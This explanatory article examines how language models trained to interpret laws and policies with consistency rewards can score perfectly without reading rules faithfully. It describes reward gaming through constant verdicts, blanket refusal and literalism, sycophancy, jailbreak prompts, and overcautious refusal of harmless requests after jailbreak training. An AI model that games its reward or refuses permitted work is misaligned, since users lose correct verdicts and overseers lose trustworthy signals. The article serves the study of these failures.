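# How AI interpreters of law and policy can satisfy consistency rewards without reading the rule faithfully

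## What consistency rewards ask of a model that applies rules

A rule interpreter is a language model that reads a written rule and a description of a case and returns a verdict on whether the rule applies or whether the case violates it. The rule may be a statute, an insurance contract, a company's privacy policy or a safety policy for another AI system. Correct verdicts are often disputed or expensive to obtain, so a developer may train the model with a consistency reward, which is easier to check. A consistency reward encourages the model to give the same verdict when the wording changes and to treat like cases alike, without checking whether its verdicts are correct.

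Courts have come close to using models as rule interpreters. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes two 2024 opinions in which the US federal judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of a disputed term: "landscaping", in a contractor's insurance dispute involving an in-ground trampoline, and "physically restrained". Companies that run support services go further and let the model decide, giving it their quality rules and having it grade each conversation. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (Han and Kim, 2026) examined this practice in Korean services, whose rules resemble short statutes, with negations, conditions and clauses beginning "this does not apply if".

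AI developers also use interpreters on other AI systems. In constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a model compares responses against written principles, and developers then train the final system on its preferences, so a misreading of a principle affects that system's behaviour. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) writes the interpreter's task as a function J(s, T(C)), where s is the record of what an agent observed and did, C is the set of rules, and T is a way of reading them, for instance narrowly by the text or broadly by the purpose. Two interpreters with the same rule and the same facts can still differ in T.

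### A rule with one exception

A company policy might read, "Staff may not share customer records outside the company without written approval, unless delay would put someone at serious risk." Two cases, each paired with an edited version, show most of what can go wrong.

| Case | Facts | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An employee sends customer records to a marketing firm without written approval. | Violation |
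| 1, edited | The same, except that a manager gave written approval beforehand. | No violation |
| 2 | An employee sends an unconscious customer's allergy record to a hospital without written approval. | No violation |
| 2, edited | The hospital wants the record for research, nobody is in danger, and there is still no approval. | Violation |

Each case has two wordings, for a total of eight descriptions. The two wordings of case 2 might be "A hospital was treating an unconscious customer, and an employee sent over her allergy record without waiting for written approval" and "Without written approval, an employee released a customer's allergy record to the hospital where she lay unconscious."

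Fidelity is the degree to which an interpreter's verdicts follow from what the rule requires, including its exceptions, given the facts. A material fact is one that could change the correct verdict under the rule. Written approval and danger to a person are material here, but whether the employee used email or a courier is not.

Paraphrase invariance means giving the same verdict when the rule or the case is reworded without a change of meaning. The two hospital sentences above reword the case, and the rule could be reworded as "Customer records may leave the company only with written approval, except where waiting would seriously endanger someone." Cross-case consistency means giving the same verdict in different cases that are alike in every material fact. If the employee in Case 1 had sent the records to a polling company instead, the verdict should still be "violation". Cross-case consistency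 is harder to test than paraphrase invariance because somebody must first interpret the rule to decide which facts are material.

All of these tests use a should-not-change edit: a change to the wording, the facts or the rule that leaves the correct verdict as it was. A should-change edit alters a material fact, or the content of the rule, so that the correct verdict changes too. Both edited twins in the table are of this kind. So is deleting the "unless" clause, which turns Case 2 into a violation with no change to its facts. Sensitivity is changing the verdict, in the right direction, after a should-change edit. (Studies of prompting often use the same word for a fault, a verdict that moves with the phrasing.)

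The flip rate is the share of cases in which a verdict changes after an edit. A faithful interpreter has a low flip rate after should-not-change edits and a high one after should-change edits. Coverage is the share of cases in which the model commits to a verdict.

### Why correct verdicts are scarce

The four cases in the table are easy to label, but many real rules depend on phrases that careful readers interpret differently, so a developer has no obvious set of correct answers. He et al. took 56 principles from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models and rewrote them as declarative rules. Five open models, released in 2024 and 2025, then judged whether chatbot responses in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, the models lacked consensus on more than half of the conversations. They lacked consensus on more than 85% for the rule that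 the response "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

A single dissenter among the five interpreters is enough to count as "lacked consensus". A finer measure in the same study is the entropy of the verdicts, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of interpreters giving each verdict. With two possible verdicts and base-2 logarithms, H is 0 when all five agree, about 0.72 when they split four to one, and about 0.97 when they split three to two.

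Part of the trouble is that legislators sometimes leave a phrase open, either because each side can then vote for the meaning it prefers or because they cannot foresee the cases. For example, "minimize harm" can cover only physical injury, or emotional and reputational damage as well. He and colleagues told all five models to read in one specified way, which generally reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules, though not under every way of reading. But interpreters who all read narrowly will tend to agree whether or not the drafters meant the rule narrowly.

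An answer key can be built for some legal tasks, although some legal scholars hold that there is "no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning", a line that Arbel and Hoffman (2026) quote from their critics in *Generative Gap Filling*. Arbel and Hoffman took signed contracts, hid a term that the parties had negotiated, and asked readers to predict it from the rest of the document. Lay readers recovered the term about half the time, experienced lawyers 59% of the time, and language models 88% of the time. The models' accuracy fell to around 60% where the parties had chosen something unusual for the market. The method works only where somebody has written the answer down, and nobody has written down whether a two-hour wait counts as "serious risk" under a privacy policy.

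Court outcomes could also serve as labels, but they are noisy for hard questions. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, built 500 questions from US federal appeals decisions in which one judge on the panel dissented. Each question gives the facts and both sides' best arguments, with names changed, and the model must pick the side that should win. Three leading models of late 2024 matched the court's majority 54%, 53% and 46% of the time, while random guessing would match it 50% of the time.

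### How often the verdict moves

In the same experiment, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme measured stability by putting each question to each model 20 times in identical words, with the settings that should make output as repeatable as possible. They counted a question as unstable if the 20 answers did not all name the same party. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. A legal expert who read pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound analysis in them; the models had weighed the arguments differently on different runs. Appeals judges split on these questions, so the figures are weak evidence about routine cases. They also don't measure whether answers change when a question is reworded.

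In a study led from Georgetown University, Purushothama and colleagues asked 15 models about 138 insurance scenarios, wording each question nine ways without changing the policy text or the facts. The wordings included "is John covered, yes or no?", the same question with "no or yes", and "do you disagree that John is not covered?" In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, the model gave each verdict at least once across the nine wordings.

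That number needs care because most of the models were small or had little training beyond the first stage, and the full set ranged from GPT-2 (2019) to Llama 3.3 (late 2024). Some of the nine forms also confuse people, but even without the four most troublesome forms, only a third of the combinations were unanimous. GPT-4, the most heavily engineered model in the set, gave the same verdict on at least eight of the nine forms in 68 of the 138 scenarios.

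Newer measurements are lower but not zero. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) reports that rewording the question changed the verdict in 13.8% to 23.3% of human-rights cases for five open models, most with 8 to 14 billion parameters. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on general benchmarks and found that mismatch rates between answers to paraphrased questions reached more than 23%, while overall accuracy barely changed.

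Han and Kim's data, from October 2026, are the most recent and the closest to the customer-records rule. Han and Kim wrote each requirement in two forms with the same meaning, as a condition ("if the client has not asked for advice, ...") and as a requirement with an exception. Six low-cost models changed their verdict between the two forms in 14.9% of cases with Korean rules and 11.0% with English ones. The rates between positive and negated forms of the same requirement were 14.1% for Korean and 12.1% for English. In one case, a model correctly noted that the counsellor had summarised the conversation, but still marked a violation of a rule that required a summary.

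A larger model, Claude Opus 5.5, flipped its verdict in 0% to 3.5% of the constructed cases. But Claude had drafted the test materials, and nearly a tenth of that model's verdicts were missing, which may explain part of its lead.

Some of this movement is noise that appears even when a model is asked the identical thing again, so a flip rate without a repeat baseline overstates the effect of wording. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of 880 items, therefore compares each model's agreement across wordings with its agreement across identical repeats. Across 25 models, rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks, but by a practically meaningful amount on only two of them.

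### From agreement to a reward

Flips are useful to a developer because they reveal errors without an answer key. Han and Kim reason that two equivalent versions of a rule cannot require opposite verdicts on the same case, so a model that gives opposite verdicts has made a mistake. If a share f of equivalent pairs flip, at least f/2 of the verdicts across all the pairs are wrong. A flip rate of 14.1% implies an error rate of at least 7%. But a flip rate of zero does not limit the error rate. This minimum also holds only if the question has one right answer, which is doubtful for cases that divide appeals judges.

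Faghih and colleagues found that models often answer correctly under at least one wording of a question they get wrong under another, which suggests that they have the knowledge but express it unreliably. Training for agreement might then lead them to give the right answer under every wording, but it might equally lead them to give the wrong one, since agreement alone does not favour either.

A consistency reward turns the comparison into a number. Suppose a model gives verdicts v₁ to vₘ on m wordings of one case. A simple version scores each verdict by the share of the others that match it:

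Rᵢ = (1/(m − 1)) · Σ 1[vᵢ = vⱼ], summed over all j other than i,

where 1[ ] is 1 if the two verdicts match and 0 if they do not. With two wordings of Case 1, each verdict earns 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. The last column of the table, the correct verdict, appears nowhere in the formula.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is one common way to train on such a number. The model samples several answers to a prompt, and a scoring function rates each one. The method subtracts the group's average rating from each rating and usually divides the result by the spread of the group's ratings. Training then makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely. If every answer in the group gets the same rating, the ratings provide no training signal.

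The training therefore reinforces whatever scores above the group's average, and faithful reading is only one way to do that. Some models already give stable answers for other reasons. Three of the 15 models in the Georgetown study gave the same answer to all 138 insurance scenarios when asked the plain yes-or-no question. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) had models label which rules an automated checker of AI agents could verify. It found that GPT-4o's labels were nearly stable under paraphrase because the model gave almost every rule the same label. When fixed templates reframed the question, GPT-4o changed its label on 44% of the borderline rules, compared with 7% of the clear ones.

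A degenerate strategy is a way of answering that scores well on a reward but fails at what the reward was designed to measure. Four such strategies matter for models that interpret rules. A model with a constant answer returns the same verdict, such as "violation", in every case. A model that uses blanket refusal never gives a verdict, which earns a full score if the reward counts two refusals as agreement. Literalism applies the plain meaning of the rule's main clause and ignores its purpose, exceptions or context. On this reading, the employee who sent the allergy record to the hospital broke the rule because nobody had approved it in writing. A model indifferent to material facts decides by something the edits don't change, such as who received the records. It finds a violation in every transfer to a marketing firm and in no transfer to a hospital, whether or not the transfer was approved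 or there was an emergency.

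## Why perfect consistency does not imply a faithful reading

All four degenerate strategies can earn a perfect consistency reward, and a short proof covers the simplest of them, the constant answer. Let x and x′ be two wordings of one case, and let π(v | x) be the probability that an interpreter returns verdict v after reading x. If the interpreter draws its verdict on each wording separately, its expected reward is the probability that the two verdicts match:

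R = Σ π(v | x) · π(v | x′), summed over all possible verdicts v.

An interpreter that answers "violation" to everything has π("violation" | x) = π("violation" | x′) = 1. Every other term is 0, so R = 1, which is the maximum because R is a probability.

*Consistency as Inductive Bias* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives this proof for models that answer questions about images, where the two "wordings" are a picture and a rotated copy of it. A model that always gives the same answer, a₀, has an expected agreement reward of 1, but its accuracy is 0 on any question where a₀ is wrong.

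R reaches a perfect score of 1 only when the interpreter puts all of its probability on the same verdict for both wordings, but the score does not depend on which verdict that is.

Some developers train with a loss instead, which compares the model's full set of probabilities under the two wordings and penalises any gap. A common measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = Σ π(v | x) · log[π(v | x) / π(v | x′)],

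which is zero exactly when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The constant interpreter has identical probabilities under every wording, so its loss is zero. So is the loss of an interpreter that tosses a fair coin for every case, although the matching reward would give that interpreter only 0.5.

Zou and colleagues also prove that every model has a perfectly consistent counterpart with the same average accuracy. To construct it, they replace the model's probabilities under each wording with their average across the wordings. Suppose a model finds a violation in Case 1 with probability 0.9 under one wording and 0.5 under the other. After averaging, the probability is 0.7 under both. The loss falls to zero, while average accuracy stays at 0.7. They present the lemma as reassurance that consistency need not reduce accuracy, but it also implies that a model can have zero loss at any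 level of accuracy.

### Sorting cases too coarsely

The constant answer is the most extreme of many ways to be consistent. An interpreter in effect sorts descriptions into bins and gives everything in a bin the same verdict. The constant interpreter has one bin. A faithful interpreter of the customer-records rule has four, because it sorts by whether there was written approval and whether a person was in danger. It finds a violation only in the bin with neither approval nor danger.

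Two wordings of one case describe the same facts, so any sorting that depends only on facts puts them in the same group. They stay together when two groups are merged, so merging never lowers consistency. But it lowers accuracy whenever the rule requires different verdicts for the merged groups.

With four bins and two possible verdicts, there are 2⁴ = 16 interpreters that give the same verdict to every case in a bin. All 16 score perfectly on paraphrase invariance and cross-case consistency, because their verdicts stay the same when a case is reworded or replaced by a different case with the same material facts, but only one of them is faithful. A rule with five yes-or-no material facts has 32 bins and more than four billion such interpreters, of which still only one is faithful.

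The literalist sorts cases more finely than the constant answer but less finely than the faithful reading. It separates them by approval but ignores danger, so it has two categories where the rule needs four. The model that relies only on who receives the records is slightly different, because the recipient isn't a material fact. Still, rewording a case never changes the recipient, so this model also gives both wordings the same verdict.

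The table shows each interpreter's scores on the four cases of the running example. Consistency is the share of cases in which the interpreter gives both wordings the same verdict, and two refusals count as a match.

| Interpreter | Sorts by | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "violation" | Nothing | 4/4 | 2/4 |
| Always refuses | Nothing | 4/4 | 0/4 |
| Recipient only | Who receives the records | 4/4 | 2/4 |
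| Literalist | Written approval | 4/4 | 3/4 |
| Careful reader with a 10% error rate | Approval and danger, with slips | 0.82 (expected) | 0.90 (expected) |

The literalist gets only Case 2 wrong. The careful reader understands the whole rule but gets any single reading wrong one time in ten. Its two verdicts are both right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so they match with probability 0.82. The most accurate interpreter in the table therefore earns the lowest reward, below a model that never gives a verdict.

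This calculation assumes that the careful reader's errors on the two wordings are independent, but they are probably correlated. A model that doesn't infer why a hospital would need an unconscious patient's allergy record will fail to identify the danger in either wording. If ρ is the correlation between the two errors, the expected consistency is 1 − 0.18 · (1 − ρ). It rises from 0.82 at ρ = 0 to 0.91 at ρ = 0.5 and to 1 at ρ = 1, while accuracy stays at 0.90. A model can therefore increase its reward by making the same mistakes on both wordings, without lowering its error rate.

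With independent errors at rate e, expected consistency is (1 − e)² + e², which has the same value for e and 1 − e. A reader who is wrong nine times in ten therefore scores 0.82, the same as a reader who is wrong one time in ten.

### What rewording can expose

Paraphrase tests do catch some unfaithful readings. For example, a model might find a violation whenever a description contains the exact phrase "without written approval". The two hospital descriptions present the same case, but one contains that phrase and the other has "without waiting for written approval". The model would return opposite verdicts, which would lower its consistency reward.

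Paraphrasing does not expose the literalist, because the literalist responds to meaning. It detects that nobody had approved the transfer, however the case is worded, and applies the main clause of the rule. A good paraphrase preserves the whole meaning of a case, including the part the literalist uses, so more paraphrases, or more inventive ones, will not help. The test has to change the facts. When the emergency in Case 2 becomes a research request, the correct verdict changes from "no violation" to "violation", while the literalist's verdict stays at "violation".

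Rewording the rule can expose a cruder literalist model that skips any clause beginning with "unless". The customer-records rule could also read, "Where delay would put someone at serious risk, staff may share customer records outside the company; otherwise they need written approval." The exception comes first in this version, so a model that reads only the opening clause would change its verdict on some cases. The flips that Han and Kim measured between conditions and exceptions may partly reflect this skipping. A model that reads the exception but gives it no weight would pass this test too.

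### Who decides which cases are alike

Cross-case consistency seems to be a stricter requirement, and it is for the recipient-only model. Case 1 and the edited Case 2 have the same material facts, since both lack approval and danger, but the model gives them opposite verdicts. A test that paired the two cases would detect the inconsistency.

But somebody has to choose the pairs, and that choice depends on how they read the rule. A tester who thought hospitals deserved special treatment would never pair those two cases. A tester who read the rule literally would treat Case 1, Case 2 and the edited Case 2 as alike, since none involves written approval. Of the three pairs these cases make, a literal interpreter gives matching verdicts on all three, while the faithful interpreter does so on only one, because it clears the employee in Case 2. Rewarding consistency on the literal tester's pairs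 would therefore teach a model that had understood the exception to ignore it. The same thing can happen when a language model picks the pairs.

In "Justice and Morality", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart divides the idea of justice into a constant part, the precept "treat like cases alike", and a varying criterion that determines when cases are alike for a given purpose. The precept doesn't contain the criterion. Hart's full version adds "and different cases differently", and a consistency reward has no counterpart to that second half.

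Peter Westen took the argument further in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982). He argues that "treat likes alike" has no meaning until some outside standard determines which people and which treatments are alike. That standard already settles how each person should be treated, so the appeal to equality adds nothing. Burton's reply, *Comment on "Empty Ideas"*, sets out the two propositions Westen defends: that statements of equality reduce to simpler statements of rights, and that reasoning in terms of equality causes confusion. Cohen's *Is Equal Protection Like Oakland?* restates the point for American constitutional law. The Fourteenth Amendment guarantees equal protection to people who are "similarly situated", but the idea of equality does not determine who they are.

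Westen's first step applies directly to consistency rewards. His second step fits less well, because a developer may know which facts are material without knowing the verdict they lead to. A company's lawyers might agree that only approval and danger matter under the privacy policy and still disagree about how serious a danger has to be. With that partial knowledge, the developer can use consistency across cases to rule out the recipient-only model, but not any of the 16 interpreters whose verdicts depend only on approval and danger.

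In *Is Equality a Totally Empty Idea?*, Anthony D'Amato defends equality against Westen. He accepts much of Westen's criticism of legal rhetoric but argues that a single counterexample would refute such an absolute thesis, and he offers a hypothetical case as one. Other scholars replied that Westen had shown only that equality is insufficient on its own, not that it is meaningless. In their view, differences in treatment matter because of equality. Han and Kim similarly treat flips as evidence of a mistake.

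Peters (1997) agrees with Westen that the traditional principle of equality is a tautology, because it only means that people entitled to equal treatment are entitled to equal treatment. But he also identifies a version that is not a tautology, in which one person's treatment is itself a reason to treat another person the same way. A consistency reward works like this second version. The verdict on one wording becomes a reason to give the same verdict on the other, even if the first verdict was wrong.

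Consistent verdicts may have some value for fairness. An employee has a grievance if the company disciplines them for something a colleague did without punishment, even if both broke the rule. But this fairness doesn't show that the interpreter has read the rule correctly.

### Where training is likely to end up

The argument so far shows that bad interpreters can earn the maximum reward, but not that training produces them. Depending on where a model starts, it may reach a faithful reading long before it comes close to always giving the same answer.

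Some evidence supports this more hopeful view. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning and found that, when a new task has many solutions, reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs tends towards the one closest to the starting model, measured by KL divergence. The experiments were about learning new tasks, so applying the result to a consistency reward is an extrapolation.

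If it does apply, consistency training might simply remove the careful reader's slips. Moving from a 90% chance of the correct verdict to certainty has a divergence of log(1/0.9), or about 0.11, while moving to certainty in the wrong verdict has a divergence of log(1/0.1), or about 2.3. Always answering "violation" requires the first move on two of the four cases and the second on the other two, for an average of 1.2. The faithful interpreter requires only the first move, so it is about 11 times closer to the careful reader.

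The same preference for nearby solutions would preserve literalism. If the starting model finds a violation in the hospital emergency 90% of the time and reads the other three cases well, the nearest perfectly consistent interpreter is the literalist, at an average divergence of 0.11. The faithful interpreter is further away, so training would lead the model to find a violation in the emergency every time.

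Mathematical analyses of a closely related reward give the same picture. A majority-vote reward samples several answers to a question and pays those that match the most common one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proposition that this reward drives the probability of the model's initially most likely answer to 1, whether or not the answer is right. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, calculates the average push for a question with two possible answers and three samples:

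F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1),

where p is the probability of one of the answers. F is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. A model that starts at 60% for the correct verdict tends to move towards 100%, and one that starts at 40% tends to move towards zero. The expected agreement between two independent verdicts, p² + (1 − p)², produces a push of the same shape.

When a model starts near an even split between two answers, the average push toward either is weak and chance matters more. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) derives the probability that the answer initially in second place ends up winning. When each answer has its own adjustable score and the two leaders are close, this is the probability that a normally distributed random variable exceeds the initial gap between them, relative to the sampling noise. In one simulated example, the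 runner-up won 30% of the time. A model may start near an even split on a disputed phrase such as "serious risk", so two training runs could settle on opposite readings and then apply them with equal consistency.

A constant answer across many different cases needs a further ingredient, because each case on its own would simply settle on its initial favourite. Ding's explanation is that all the cases share the model's parameters. In a simplified model with N questions, the preference on question i is zᵢ = uᵢ + λv. Here uᵢ belongs to that question alone, v is common to all of them, and λ is the strength of the common part. For a rule interpreter, v could be a general leaning towards "violation". Each uᵢ receives only 1/N of the training signal, whereas v receives a contribution from every question. With more questions, the individual preferences take longer to settle, and the common leaning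 has more time to grow. Ding derives a critical number of questions above which everything converges on one answer:

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln[F*/F(a)]).

In this formula, δ is the size of the random imbalance that starts the process, F* is the maximum push, and F(a) is the push at the model's initial confidence. In simulations with λ = 0.1 and a model that initially gave its most common answer 62% of the time, the threshold was about 536 questions. A model that started above roughly 79% on every question never collapsed in these simulations, but starting that high did not reliably prevent collapse in a small neural network.

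The formula assumes that half the questions initially favour each answer. Real compliance data are often lopsided, since most employees follow most rules. In Ding's equations, a lopsided set strengthens the more common leaning from the first step, so the threshold for a rule interpreter might be lower than the formula gives.

Developers could try to block the constant answer directly by adding a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced across each batch of questions. Ding tested this on a small network that had to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. The network stopped giving one answer to everything, but its answers followed a pattern unrelated to the sums, and accuracy still fell to chance. The recipient-only interpreter has much the same fault. It already gives both verdicts equally often on the four cases, so a balance bonus would not correct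 it.

### Penalties and other rewards

Many training set-ups include a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which should discourage the model from always giving the same answer. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual form of this penalty protects the verdict poorly. The penalty applies separately to each token, the short pieces of text a language model produces one at a time. Because the verdict takes up only a few tokens at the end of a long analysis, changing it alone adds much less penalty than changing the whole analysis. A model trained this way could keep writing analyses that discuss the hospital, the emergency and the missing approval, and finish every one with "violation".

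Ye and colleagues prove that a single shared answer is a stable end point for GRPO with a majority-vote reward, but a large enough penalty would still prevent this, because the proof holds only if the penalty doesn't outweigh the reward. The proof also treats the preference for each answer as a single number shared across all inputs, which is a considerable simplification.

Other rewards can also change the result. If a developer can reward correct verdicts on even some of the cases, a constant answer loses reward on those it gets wrong. Zou and colleagues reward agreement only when both answers are correct. A reward for neat formatting or for citing the rule does not change the result, because a constant interpreter can earn it in full.

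Wrong votes may also do less harm than they seem to. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines when majority-vote rewards can replace checking against correct answers, looking at whole batches of questions rather than single ones. As Hwang and colleagues summarise its explanation, errors on different questions cancel out when they are inconsistent with each other. This is plausible for mathematics, where wrong answers are scattered over many different numbers, but it is less reassuring for rules. A model that overlooks exceptions to prohibitions wrongly answers "violation" whenever an exception applies, so these errors add up instead of cancelling out.

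### Why GRPO gives no way out

Suppose training has gone wrong, and GRPO samples eight verdicts on the hospital emergency, seven of them "violation" and one, correctly, "no violation". Relative to the group, each of the seven scores about +0.38 and the correct one about −2.65. With 15 verdicts against one, the scores are +0.26 and −3.87. In general, if s is the majority's share, its members score √((1 − s)/s) and the dissenters score −√(s/(1 − s)). *JURY-RL* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of majority-vote rewards under GRPO, because as consensus strengthens, the majority's scores shrink towards zero and the penalty on each dissenter grows without limit. Here, training therefore penalises each correct verdict more heavily as correct verdicts become rarer.

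When all eight verdicts agree, every score is zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward-dependent part of the GRPO objective then has zero gradient, so it doesn't change the model. Only the penalty for drifting, if the developer uses one, can still change it.

Hwang and colleagues found that this can last in practice. They counted a question as settled once one answer reached a probability of 95%, and kept training on some sets of questions after that point. Of 1,792 settled questions, none later switched to another answer.

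The faithful interpreter is a resting point for the same reason, so the consistency reward will not push a model away once it gets there. This is also true of the other 15 interpreters that sort by approval and danger or by something coarser, and of the recipient-only model. Where a model ends up depends on where it started and what happened during training.

The zero gradient also makes the problem hard to fix later. A developer who notices that the model always answers "violation" might add a reward for correct verdicts. All eight samples would then earn zero for correctness on Case 2 and full marks on Case 1. Since the rewards within each group would still be equal, GRPO's gradient would still be zero. The correctness reward has to be added while the model still sometimes gives the right verdict. Supervised fine-tuning on correct examples could still fix the model, because it doesn't require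 the model to produce the right verdict by itself.

*EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews several remedies for tied groups. One method samples again until the rewards differ, another predicts which prompts will produce ties and skips them, and a third builds a training signal from the model's uncertainty over individual tokens. If a model always outputs "violation", sampling again would never produce different rewards, and skipping tied prompts would leave none to train on. The uncertainty signal would update the model, but it contains no information about what the rule requires.

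The penalty for drifting does pull a collapsed model back towards its starting point, but if the model began with a literalist reading, the penalty pulls it back towards literalism. Zou and colleagues leave the penalty out of their training, following what they describe as recent practice.

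## Experiments that trained models to give the same answer

Most experiments that trained models directly for agreement come from outside law, in medical imaging, chatbot safety, question answering and robotics. But several used yes-or-no questions, which have the same form as "does this case violate the rule?", and in one of these experiments the model ended up giving the same answer to every question.

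### Chest X-rays and the answer "Yes"

In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) studied MedGemma-4B, a Google model that answers questions about medical images. For one chest X-ray, the model leaned strongly towards yes when asked "Is there pleural effusion?" but slightly towards no when asked "Is pleural fluid present?", which means the same thing. The test set had 158 questions, half with the correct answer "yes" and half "no". Rewording changed the model's answer to 23 of them, a flip rate of 14.6%.

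They first trained the model on a consistency loss alone. Let p(v) and p′(v) be the probabilities of answer v under the two wordings. The loss is the KL divergence taken in both directions and averaged:

L_cons = ½ · [D(p ‖ p′) + D(p′ ‖ p)].

With only two answers, this simplifies to ½ · [p(yes) − p′(yes)] · (m − m′), where m and m′ are the log-odds of "yes" under the first and second wordings. The formula does not use the correct answer. For the pleural effusion question, m was 8.75 and m′ was −0.625, which gives a loss of about 3.05.

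After one pass through the training data, the model answered "Yes" to every question, whatever the image showed. Accuracy fell from 84% to about 50%, the share of questions whose correct answer was yes.

Sadanandan and Behzadan then added a correctness term, where y is the correct answer:

L_acc = −log p(y) − log p′(y), and L = L_cons + λ · L_acc, with λ = 1.

A small calculation shows why this helps. If a model gives the correct answer with probability 0.9 under one wording and 0.8 under the other, its consistency loss is about 0.04 and its accuracy loss is about 0.33. A constant model has no consistency loss, but on a balanced set of questions its accuracy loss is at least 1.39, and about 4.6 if it says "yes" with 99% confidence. In this example, the constant model therefore has the lower consistency loss but the higher combined loss for any λ above about 0.04. The workable range was narrower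 in real training, because in preliminary runs lower weights risked partial collapse and higher ones reduced the gain in consistency.

With the combined loss and 500 labelled pairs of questions, the flip rate fell to 4.4%, or 7 questions out of 158. Accuracy also fell, from 84.2% before training to 82.3%, a difference of three questions. The model answered "yes" to 76 questions, close to the 79 for which "yes" was correct. On 250 questions from a Spanish X-ray collection that it had not trained on, the flip rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%.

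The evidence comes from one small model and one type of question, and Sadanandan and Behzadan describe the collapse in prose without a table of repeated runs. They also report no run that used the correctness term alone, so the correct-answer labels might account for much of the improvement. Every training pair needed such a label, and developers who turn to a consistency reward are short of correct answers.

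The collapse is a little surprising because the model started with an average accuracy of 84%, and in Ding's simulations of majority-vote training, models that started above roughly 79% on every question never collapsed. But an 84% average is a weaker condition, since the model can still be close to evenly split on some questions. Also, a majority-vote reward reinforces the current answer, whereas the KL loss only pulls the answers to the two wordings together, so a model can move both from a confident "no" to a confident "yes" and incur no KL loss at the end.

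### Anchoring the answer to a clean prompt

Developers can train a model to keep its answer the same without labels by using its own earlier answer as the target. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two problems. Sycophancy is agreeing with a user's opinion even when it is wrong. A jailbreak is added text, such as an instruction to play a character who never refuses, that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it would otherwise decline.

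The version that works on outputs is called bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), and Chua and colleagues introduced it in 2024. It has four steps:

1. Take a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question.
2. Make an altered copy by adding something that should not affect the answer, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?"
3. Give the clean prompt to the model before training starts, and save its response.
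4. Train the model to produce that saved response when it receives the altered prompt.

For the customer-records rule, the clean prompt could be Case 1 and the altered prompt could add "My manager is sure this was fine." If the model originally found a violation in Case 1, training would teach it to find one despite the manager's opinion.

Irpan and colleagues also introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which applies the same idea to the model's internal state. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. ACT records these activations on the clean prompt and trains the model to reproduce them on the altered one. The loss is

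L_ACT = average over t and l of ‖h(t, l; altered) − h₀(t, l; clean)‖²,

where h is the activation of the model being trained at token t and layer l, and h₀ is that of the original model, which stays fixed.

Before training any model this way, they tested the idea by copying the activations from the clean prompt into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, while it read the altered prompt. The model then resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%.

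ACT needs matching tokens in the two prompts. Training on all positions made the model unstable, so Irpan and colleagues used only the identical text at the end of both prompts. This works well when one prompt adds an opinion and leaves the rest of the question intact, but it is awkward for paraphrases. The two descriptions of the hospital emergency, for example, share little except whatever question follows them. BCT can handle paraphrases, but the developer has to decide which wording counts as the clean one.

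The saved answers stop the model from drifting to a constant answer, as long as they vary across cases. If the original model found a violation in Case 1 and none in Case 2, a model that always answers "violation" matches the target for Case 1 but incurs a large loss on Case 2. The targets come from the original model, so they stay fixed during training, whereas under the X-ray consistency loss both answers could change together.

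BCT also trains the model to copy the saved answer when that answer is wrong. If the original model read Case 2 literally and found a violation, BCT would teach it to find one however the case was presented. At best, the training makes the model perform as well on altered prompts as it does on clean ones.

The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most capable model in the experiments. Irpan and colleagues trained separate versions for sycophancy and for jailbreaks.

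| Measure | Before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resists a user's wrong suggestion | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy on the same questions without a suggestion | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |
| Jailbreaks that succeed (ClearHarm test) | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Answers harmless requests (XSTest) | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Answers harmless requests (WildJailbreak) | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

Gemini already resisted most wrong suggestions, so training reduced its sycophancy only slightly. The open model Gemma 3 27B had more room to improve. Its rate of resisting wrong suggestions rose from 67.8% to 79.5% with BCT and to 80.1% with ACT, and its accuracy on the plain questions rose slightly with both methods.

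BCT nearly eliminated the jailbreaks on ClearHarm but also made Gemini refuse many more legitimate requests. Both tests of legitimate requests consist of prompts that look harmful but aren't, so they overstate how often an ordinary user would notice the extra refusals. The tests are also small, with 86 and 105 prompts, but the drop of 25 percentage points in requests answered on WildJailbreak is too large to be due to chance.

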